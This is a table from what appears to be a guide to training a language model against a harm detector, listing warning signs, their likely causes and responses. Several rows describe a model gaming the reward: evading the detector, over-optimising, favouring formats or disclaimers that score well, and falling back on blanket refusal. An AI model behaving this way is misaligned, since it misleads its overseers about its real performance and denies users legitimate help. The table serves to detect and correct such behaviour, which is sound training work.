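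### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The passed share rises while the passed amount falls | Training removes the easily detected harm first | Continue, and have people read some of the passed answers |
| The passed amount rises by either measuring judge's standard | Evasion, or a judge whose rules differ | Pause and label the disputed answers; if they are harmful, go back to an earlier version and change the detector or the form of the reward |
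| Flagged answers become rare while answers get shorter and refusals more common | Blanket refusal | Reward helpfulness, and add harmless prompts that look dangerous |
| One format, opening phrase or disclaimer spreads quickly | The detector or the helpfulness model favours it | Add it to stored answers, remove it from others, and see whether the scores change |
| The reward climbs while held-out correctness stays flat or falls | Over-optimisation | Return to the best earlier version and keep the policy closer to its reference |
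| Most groups have identical rewards | Yes/no verdicts are too coarse, or the detector flags nearly everything | Check the false-alarm rate, then try the probability |
| The flagged share jumps between two steps | A new detector version or a changed prompt | Rescore stored answers and restore the frozen version |
| Neighbouring saved versions or different seeds give very different results | Unstable training | Test several versions, add seeds, and lower the learning rate |
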